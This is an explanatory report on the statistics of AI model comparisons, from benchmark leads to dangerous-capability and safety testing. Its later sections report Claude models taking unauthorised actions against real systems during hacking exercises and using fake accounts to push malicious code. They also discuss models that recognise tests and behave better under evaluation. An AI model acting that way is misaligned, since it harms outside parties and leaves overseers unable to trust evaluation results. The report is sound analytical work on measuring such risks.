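| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 44% | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 58% | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
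| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 65% | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Oh's main result is that more than half of the comparisons are fragile, about 52% when pooled. The rates for the two language-model leaderboards are lower, at 39% and 44%. The five highest rates all come from two projects: TabArena, which covers prediction from tables, and TSFM-Bench, which covers forecasting. Oh split TabArena by type of problem and counted TSFM-Bench twice, once for each of two error measures.

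Fragility is more common near the top of a ranking, where authors make most state-of-the-art claims. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. The top two models' averages were only 0.07 points apart.

The thresholds are fairly lenient, and loosening one of them changes little. With a required win rate of 50% instead of 60%, the fragile share still ranged from 35% to 75%. (The paper also states that fragility stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient thresholds, which contradicts these figures.)

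### Uneven strengths and chance

The main objection to this analysis is that a model's lead can be fragile even when it isn't due to chance. In the ten-task example, A would still fail on win rate even if its results came from a million questions per task and reproduced perfectly, because its higher average comes from being much better at a few tasks. Oh acknowledges that the diagnostics can't distinguish uneven strengths from weak evidence.

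Significance tests and the three diagnostics can give very different results on the same leaderboard. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly and 39% were fragile, so at least 14% were both. On Open ASR, 54% of pairs passed all three diagnostics but only 9% differed significantly, so at least 45% passed without a significant difference. With only eight tasks, an effect size has to reach about 0.84 to be significant in a t-test, four times Oh's threshold.

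Noise can also make a uniform lead look uneven across subjects. Suppose A is one point better than B on every subject, both score near 80%, and each subject has 100 questions. Wang's rule gives a standard error of 4 points for the gap in one subject, so A would score higher than B in only about 60% of subjects.

Adding tasks shrinks the standard error of the average difference. Oh also argues that adding tasks doesn't help, because the fragile share on HELM MMLU was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. But the three diagnostics measure how the differences are distributed across tasks, and a larger sample estimates that distribution more precisely without changing it.

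A fragile result therefore counts against the claim that a model is better on most tasks, but not necessarily against the claim that it has the best average. Other checks, such as corrections for the winner's curse, account for chance directly. In either case, Oh is right that authors should write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and give the win rate and effect size beside it.

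### Reasoning gains under repeated testing

In early 2025, many researchers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had improved small models' mathematical reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retested these models under one setup, running each one ten times on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each, and three times on larger tests such as MATH-500.

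The table shows each model's gain over the model it was trained from. The z-scores, calculated from the published averages and spreads, account only for variation between runs.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | z | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +2.4 | 0.9 |
| Light-R1 (7B) | +0.7 | 0.3 | +2.0 | 0.9 |
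| II-Thought | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but these disappeared when another team retested the models. That team also found no significant improvement from STILL-3 or Light-R1, and concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks.

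That conclusion is somewhat too strict. One of the paper's charts compares the new models' average scores with the range of the original model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. By the ordinary calculation, FastCuRL improved on both competitions, and it gained 3 points on MATH-500. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 has a z-score of 2.6, though it would not remain significant after correcting for the 16 tests in the table.

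The choice of problems adds uncertainty. If DeepScaleR's advantage varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the full standard error on AIME 2024 would be about 4.5 points, and the 8.3-point gain would not be significant. Combining both years gives a gain of 8.2 points with a standard error of about 3.1, which is significant.

Some of the other gains may be real but too small for this design to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs of each version are needed to detect a gain Δ with 80% power when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ:

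n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/Δ².

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each version, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. The AIME scores in the reanalysis had about the same standard deviation, so ten runs of each version could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

Several gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to the following year's competition. LIMR, trained from a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. The team attributes this pattern to overfitting. Models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models did better. OpenThinker, for example, beat its starting model by about 18 points on both competitions.

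### Weak baselines and leaked questions

A statistically significant gain can still be misleading if the starting model was tested badly. In their 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official figures or results from standardised tests. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's correct score.

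Likely causes included the wrong prompt format, poor sampling settings, short output limits and programs that failed to recognise correct answers. Training can teach a model to cope with such a setup without improving its reasoning. Chandak and colleagues admit that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples.

Some of the improvement remains when the baseline is sound. In the *Sober Look* retests, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500. Three reinforcement-learning methods raised this to between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain far larger than the variation between runs. But the developer's own instruction-tuned version, which was already available, scored higher, at 82.9%.

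Leaked test questions can also produce large gains. One of the seven papers reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen widely used test questions in training. On a new data set without leaks, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

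Familiarity with a type of test can raise a model's score even if no answers have leaked. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, adapted base models and their fine-tuned versions to each benchmark before scoring them, using the models' own majority votes instead of an answer key. On reasoning tasks, the gap between the two versions largely disappeared. A statistically significant gap without this adaptation may therefore reflect practice with the format.

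### Apparent learning in an untrained model

Researchers increasingly look at which problems a model learns or forgets through training, as well as its average score. This makes chance errors harder to see. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model, Qwen3-8B, twice on 200 mathematics problems at temperature 0. It appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. In a follow-up test, sending the requests one at a time instead of in parallel cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When they based each result on 128 answers instead of one, the original comparison showed no problems learned and one forgotten.

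The same approach can also make a model seem to have gained a new ability. Some researchers count a problem as newly reachable if the original model never solved it in a set number of attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. When the untrained model was run again with 128 attempts per problem, 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed before counted as newly reachable because it got a single lucky answer on each.

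The researchers therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the original, untrained model and tested the results on each problem against that baseline, correcting for the number of problems. Learning from a stronger model still clearly improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Three ways of training the model on its own answers improved results on zero to two of them.

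Too few runs can also hide a real improvement. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, concluded in an earlier draft that training could not repair a particular clicking error, after no successes in 14 tries. The paper withdrew that claim when five training runs of the same method gave success rates from 0% to 86%.

### Checking launch claims from November 2026

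The same arithmetic works on current claims. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

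Suppose the index had only 100 projects and the scores were independent. The standard error of the gap would be

√((0.413 × 0.587 + 0.21 × 0.79)/100) = 6.4 points,

which gives a z-score of 3.2 and a 95% interval from about 8 to 33 points. The lead would be significant with as few as 38 projects, or about 20 under Wang's rule for paired results.

Many other leads are much smaller. The next table compares the Remote Labor Index result with the top two scores on four other benchmarks, taken from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Wang's rule estimates how many tasks each of the five benchmarks would need for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

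| Benchmark | First | Second | Gap (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% | 20 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Fable 5.2, 74.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | 6.5 | 190 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 4.4 | 430 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | Opus 5.5, 45.5% | 3.6 | 740 |
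| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Fable 5.2, 51.4% | 2.5 | 1,530 |

If AutomationBench had 300 tasks, the standard error of Gemini's lead would be 2.9 points and its 95% interval would run from about −3 to +8 points, so the result would not show which model is better. Averaging several attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed, and clustered tasks would increase it.

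The models also ran at different settings. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 ran at extra-high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so the gap between their scores partly reflects how long each could work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%, 0.7 points more than Fable. Either the safeguards or chance could explain that difference.

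Preference ratings show the same contrast between large and small gaps. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings from AA-3D, a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202. The 95% intervals were 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet, which imply standard errors of about 13 and 14 points. Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet therefore has a z-score of about 3.5, large enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for all pairs of 14 models. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus has a z-score of about 0.1.

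Even the larger lead comes from only 55 tasks. It implies that Fable would win 59.5% of direct contests with Sonnet. In the worst case, where all votes on a task agree, that win rate would have a standard error of 6.7 points and a z-score of only 1.4. So whether the lead would hold on other 3D tasks depends on how strongly the votes cluster by task.

### From benchmarks to real work

A statistically sound benchmark result may still predict performance on real work poorly, so a company may prefer to test the leading models on a sample of its own tasks. Suppose its staff grade the results and one model averages 15 points more than another. The number of tasks needed to establish that gap depends on how much the gap varies between tasks. If its standard deviation is 20 points, ten tasks are enough for significance at the 5% level, but if it is 40 points, 30 are needed. A small trial can therefore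 establish a large difference, though only for work like the tasks in the sample.

A large benchmark lead may make little difference on easier work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but judges that it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is compatible with Fable's large lead on the Remote Labor Index, because two models that do equally well on simple requests can perform very differently on whole freelance projects.

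### When a raw average is enough

Many users don't need to know which model is best, only to choose a good one. Raw averages work well for this. Suppose that one of two models is truly better by δ points and that the observed gap has a standard error of s. A user who picks the higher score chooses the worse model with probability Φ(−δ/s), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. The average loss is therefore

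δ × Φ(−δ/s).

Picking the model with the higher score loses little on average, because the choice is rarely wrong when δ is large and a wrong choice matters little when δ is small. The average loss peaks at 0.17 s, when δ is about 0.75 s. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with scores near 75%, s is about 1.9 points, so the average loss is at most 0.3 points. Waiting for a significant result would seldom be worthwhile.

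Oh accepts that averages help people find good models but objects to using them as proof that one model is better than another. A user's work may also differ from the benchmark's mix of tasks. Someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its average over MMLU's 57 subjects may get a model that is weak in chemistry.

The calculation also assumes that both models cost the same. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranked first of 74 models on a general index of AI capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but it was the most expensive of the 73 models with cost figures, at $26.54 per task, and took an average of 44 minutes. A buyer deciding whether the lead is worth the price needs an estimate of its size, with an uncertainty interval.

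## Comparing models on dangerous capabilities and safety

Developers also compare models to argue that a new model is no more useful to an attacker than the last one, or that its capabilities are still below the threshold for stronger safeguards. The more serious mistake in these comparisons is to miss a real increase in danger, whereas in a state-of-the-art claim it is to announce a lead that doesn't exist. An ordinary significance test limits only the chance of a false alarm. Small tests rarely produce significant results, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "safe" is more likely to pass a dangerous model by testing it less.

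Suppose a benchmark has 50 hacking tasks. The old model completes 10 and the new one completes 13. The new model completes seven tasks that the old one fails, and fails four that the old one completes. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.55, so the developer can truthfully report no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from −7 to +19 points, so the rate could have nearly doubled, from 20% to 39%.

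### Fixing a margin in advance

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the analyst fixes a margin m, the smallest increase that would be unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true increase is at least m. The developer can reject it, and claim that the new model is acceptably close to the old one, only if

observed increase + 1.645 × SE < m.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an error in one direction would lead to a false claim of safety. In the hacking example, the left-hand side is 17 points, which exceeds the 5-point margin, so the new model fails. It would have failed even if the two models had tied while disagreeing just as often, because the left-hand side would then have been 11 points.

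An equivalence test applies the same idea in both directions. The usual version, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), declares equivalence when the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be below −m and above +m at once. The table shows how the two questions can have different answers when the margin is 5 points.

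| 90% interval for the increase (points) | Evidence of an increase? | Increase of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | No | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 to +17 | No | No |
| +6 to +14 | Yes | No |

The third row is the hacking example. A developer who checks only for a significant increase would treat it like the first row. The second row shows an increase that is significant but small enough to accept.

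If D is the share of items on which the two models disagree and the models are truly equal, a non-inferiority test has 80% power with

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D/m²

items. With 22% disagreement and a margin of 5 points, this is about 540 tasks. If the new model is really 2 points more capable, the test has to distinguish 2 points from 5, and the number rises to about 1,500.

The margin should depend on how much harm an increase would cause. An analyst who chooses it after seeing the interval can always make the test pass. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a large cumulative increase. Ten successive models could each pass with a 5-point margin while the success rate rose by 40 points in total. Comparing every model with the same reference model, or with an absolute threshold, prevents this.

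A test establishes that a model is below an absolute threshold only if the upper limit of the model's confidence interval is below it. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and a model completes 6 of 50 tasks, or 12%. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 22%, so the test doesn't establish that the model is below the threshold.

### Claims that compressed models match their originals

Developers often release a compressed version of a model, which stores its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They usually describe the loss of quality as negligible, which is an equivalence claim. Safety results from the original apply to the compressed version only if it behaves the same way in the relevant respects.

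In August 2026, Singh audited 17 such claims in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*: seven from papers on compression methods, seven from official model pages and three from software vendors. Singh froze the protocol and the list of claims before calculating any verdict. One claim was ineligible because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source. None of the other 16 sources had set a margin in advance. None released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

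Singh therefore applied a margin of ±2 percentage points to all of them. Singh could not assess five claims. For four, the source omitted essential information, such as the number of items, and the fifth concerned partial-credit scores for image captions. Ten of the remaining 11 tests had enough items to support the claim. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, had 1,838 items but needed 2,010. That requirement depends on how often the two versions disagree, which no source reported, so Singh used typical rates from other compressed models. At a slightly lower rate, 1,838 items would have been enough.

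These tests were large enough to be informative, but only the unpublished item-level results could show whether they would have passed. Singh's sample-size requirements are also too low, because the formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power. An equivalence claim has to pass both, and two truly equal models would do so only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power overall means replacing the 0.84 in the formula with 1.28, which raises every requirement by 39%. GPTQ would then need about 2,780 items, and some of the ten tests that met Singh's requirements might be too small.

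| Benchmark | Typical disagreement after compression | Items needed for ±2 points, according to Singh | Items needed for 80% power overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

The number of items needed depends on the disagreement rate, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more. Disagreement on GPQA is low, but the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are still far too few for a two-point margin.

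Singh also examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, using public item-level results. The two models disagreed on a median of 12% of items, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the compressed model got different items right. Similarly, in a safety test, a compressed model might refuse as many harmful requests as the original but refuse different ones, and an equivalence test on the average would not reveal this. Singh therefore recommends reporting the disagreement rate alongside the change in accuracy.

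Most of the public comparisons were inconclusive, meaning they showed neither a difference nor equivalence within two points. This was true of 69% of comparisons involving older models compressed by volunteers and 78% of those involving newer models compressed by one company.

### Rare failures

Many safety tests look for rare behaviour, such as sabotage or the use of forbidden tools. The earlier power formula, with p(1 − p) as the variance for each failure rate p, gives the number of trials each model needs to distinguish two rates with 80% power. The last column of the table assumes 20 runs of each scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7.

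| Failure rates | Independent trials per model | Trials per model, 20 runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 1,300 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 15,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 158,000 |

In each row, the independent trials would produce roughly 20 failures from the safer model and 40 to 50 from the other. The comparison's precision depends on the number of failures, so a test in which neither model fails can't show which one is safer. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%.

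Pairing recovers some of the precision lost to clustering, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of scenarios.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The rate is 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. This interval applies to repeated runs of one exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Because all 43 runs used the same exercise, the sample size for estimating the rate across hacking exercises in general is closer to one than to 43.

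The number of trials can be unclear for very rare incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity, so dividing four by 481 million would understate how often it fails when it has one. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access found three of the four cases, or about one in 47,000.

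Neither rate would be a sound basis for comparing models. All four incidents occurred in exercises from the same outside partner, whose setup had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so they are closer to one cluster than to four independent events. A model that never ran in that setup would have a clean record regardless of how it behaves. The count also depends on the search method, since Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

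### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works. Policymakers and developers use it as evidence of how much models could do without supervision, so its error bars are relevant to safety.

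Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation as a form of item response theory in which human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. If p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, METR fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

separately for each model. The right-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model would have a 77% chance on a 32-minute task and a 37% chance on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be only 26 minutes.

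The version of the test that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. Experts estimated 29% of the task times instead, because too few people had succeeded or the measurements were otherwise unusable. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model attempts every task six times.

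METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap that redraws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs of each chosen task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects both data noise and prediction noise, and it treats related tasks as clusters. More runs would narrow it only slightly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results only on the rest.

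### What the intervals can distinguish

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved most of the tasks and few of them are long. METR's enlarged test, introduced in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimate depended on those 31 alone, with success rates near 50% and β = 0.6, the 95% interval would extend a factor of about 2.3 above and below the estimate, even if the tasks were independent.

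Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for two earlier models, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6's interval contains the first figure and just excludes the second, but both of those estimates also have errors. If Opus 4.5's error, as a proportion of its horizon, is as large as the error on the lower side of Opus 4.6's estimate, the ratio of 2.4 between the two Claude models' horizons has a z-score of about 1.5 with independent errors and 2.1 with a correlation of 0.5. A proper comparison would fit both models to the same redrawn tasks and calculate an interval for the ratio.

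Larger differences between models are much clearer. Opus 4.6's lower limit of 5.3 hours is far above GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes and well above the best horizon in March 2025, which was about an hour according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026). Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, Opus 4.6's interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 13 months of progress. The trend over several years is therefore far better established than the order of models released a few months apart.

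If a safety rule applied to models with horizons above 40 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 could not show that the model was exempt.

Changing the tasks also changes the estimates, even when the models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the enlarged test raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and of Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR still warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, which is why the November update needed harder ones.

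Errors in human completion times affect whether a model crosses a fixed threshold more than how it compares with another model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. If such an error affected all tasks equally, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, but a model could cross a fixed threshold. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

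Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios mean equal progress. They replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. For AI models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

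### Trials with people

A model that can't complete a dangerous task alone may still help a person complete it. Researchers measure this help, often called uplift, by randomly assigning people to work with different tools. Randomisation prevents the more skilled people from choosing the better tool. But the person is the unit of analysis, so samples are usually small.

METR's pilot study of software research, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave each participant eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4, or about 1.8 times.

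That figure measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. Giving everyone the same task removes noise from differences in task difficulty but limits the result to that task. More participants would make the estimate of 1.8 more precise, but wouldn't show whether the speed-up is similar for other kinds of research.

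Small trials are a particular problem for biological risks, where the aim is usually to rule out substantial help from the model. Suppose 14 of 40 novices complete a laboratory procedure using a model, and 10 of 40 others complete it using only internet search. The success rates are 35% and 25%, and the p-value is about 0.33. The 95% interval for the model's effect runs from −10 to +30 points, so the trial can't rule out that the model more than doubles the success rate. Ruling out an increase of 10 points with 80% power would take about 230 people in each group, even if the model gave no help. Asking each person to attempt five procedures would help less than recruiting five times as many people, because one person's attempts are likely to be correlated.

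### How risk reports reach their conclusions

Developers' risk reports combine such tests with other evidence, and the final judgement is seldom a statistical test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, uses verbal probabilities for its main claims about the risk that misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) cause a catastrophe. It calls unknown severe misalignment across all situations "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each conclude only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

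Several moderately strong arguments can justify a stronger conclusion only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. A verbal scale doesn't show which case the report assumes.

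Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

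This last criticism is about statistical power. If an assessment would have given the same reassuring result for a dangerous model, that result is weak evidence of safety. The reviewers' evidence was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR's reviews of another part of the reports, on AI that automates research, show how a risk rating can differ from a threshold decision. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both of the later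 judgements can be right, because a model should cross a warning threshold well before it becomes dangerous.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is good evidence of some acceleration, but if a threshold were set at double the earlier pace, the interval wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The developer would need to decide in advance what to do in that case. A cautious rule would apply the safeguards unless the whole interval lay below the threshold.

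Such rules are binding only if the threshold stays fixed. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but readers then need to see the results under both the old and new versions.

Outsiders can rarely check the calculations behind these decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't reproduce them.

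### Weak tests and models that recognise a test

Confidence intervals cover sampling error, but two other problems can make a dangerous model look safe, and neither shrinks as the sample grows.

The first is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. They may use poor agent software, allow too little working time or misread correct answers. In one of Singh's experiments, applying a different rule for extracting final answers to the same responses raised a model's score on GSM8K from 23% to 57%. Such faults usually make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model's upper limit is 15% and the threshold is 20%. If better software would add 10 points, the apparent 5-point safety margin doesn't exist.

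METR tries to limit this problem by choosing the agent software and fixing spurious failures on a small practice set before the main test. It also checks whether the model ran out of its token allowance, and has people review runs in which the model may have cheated. When comparing two models, it matters that both get similar effort, because a new model tested with software tuned for its predecessor may appear no more capable even when it is.

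Sometimes the procedure produces no usable estimate, which is not evidence that the model is below a threshold. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried but was unable to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second problem is evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves well in those, its observed failure rate is

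(1 − a) × f,

where f is its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose that an old model fails 1% of the time and never recognises tests, while a new one fails 2% of the time but recognises 90% of them. The new model's observed rate is 0.2%, so it looks five times safer although it is twice as dangerous. With 10,000 trials each, the expected counts are 100 failures and 20, a difference with a z-score of about 7.

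The dispute over the hacking exercise is of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or awareness of being tested. If a newer model had completed 43 runs without an incident, the difference from nine in 43 would be significant (p ≈ 0.002), but either explanation could account for it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to vary how realistic the test appears, or measure behaviour in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
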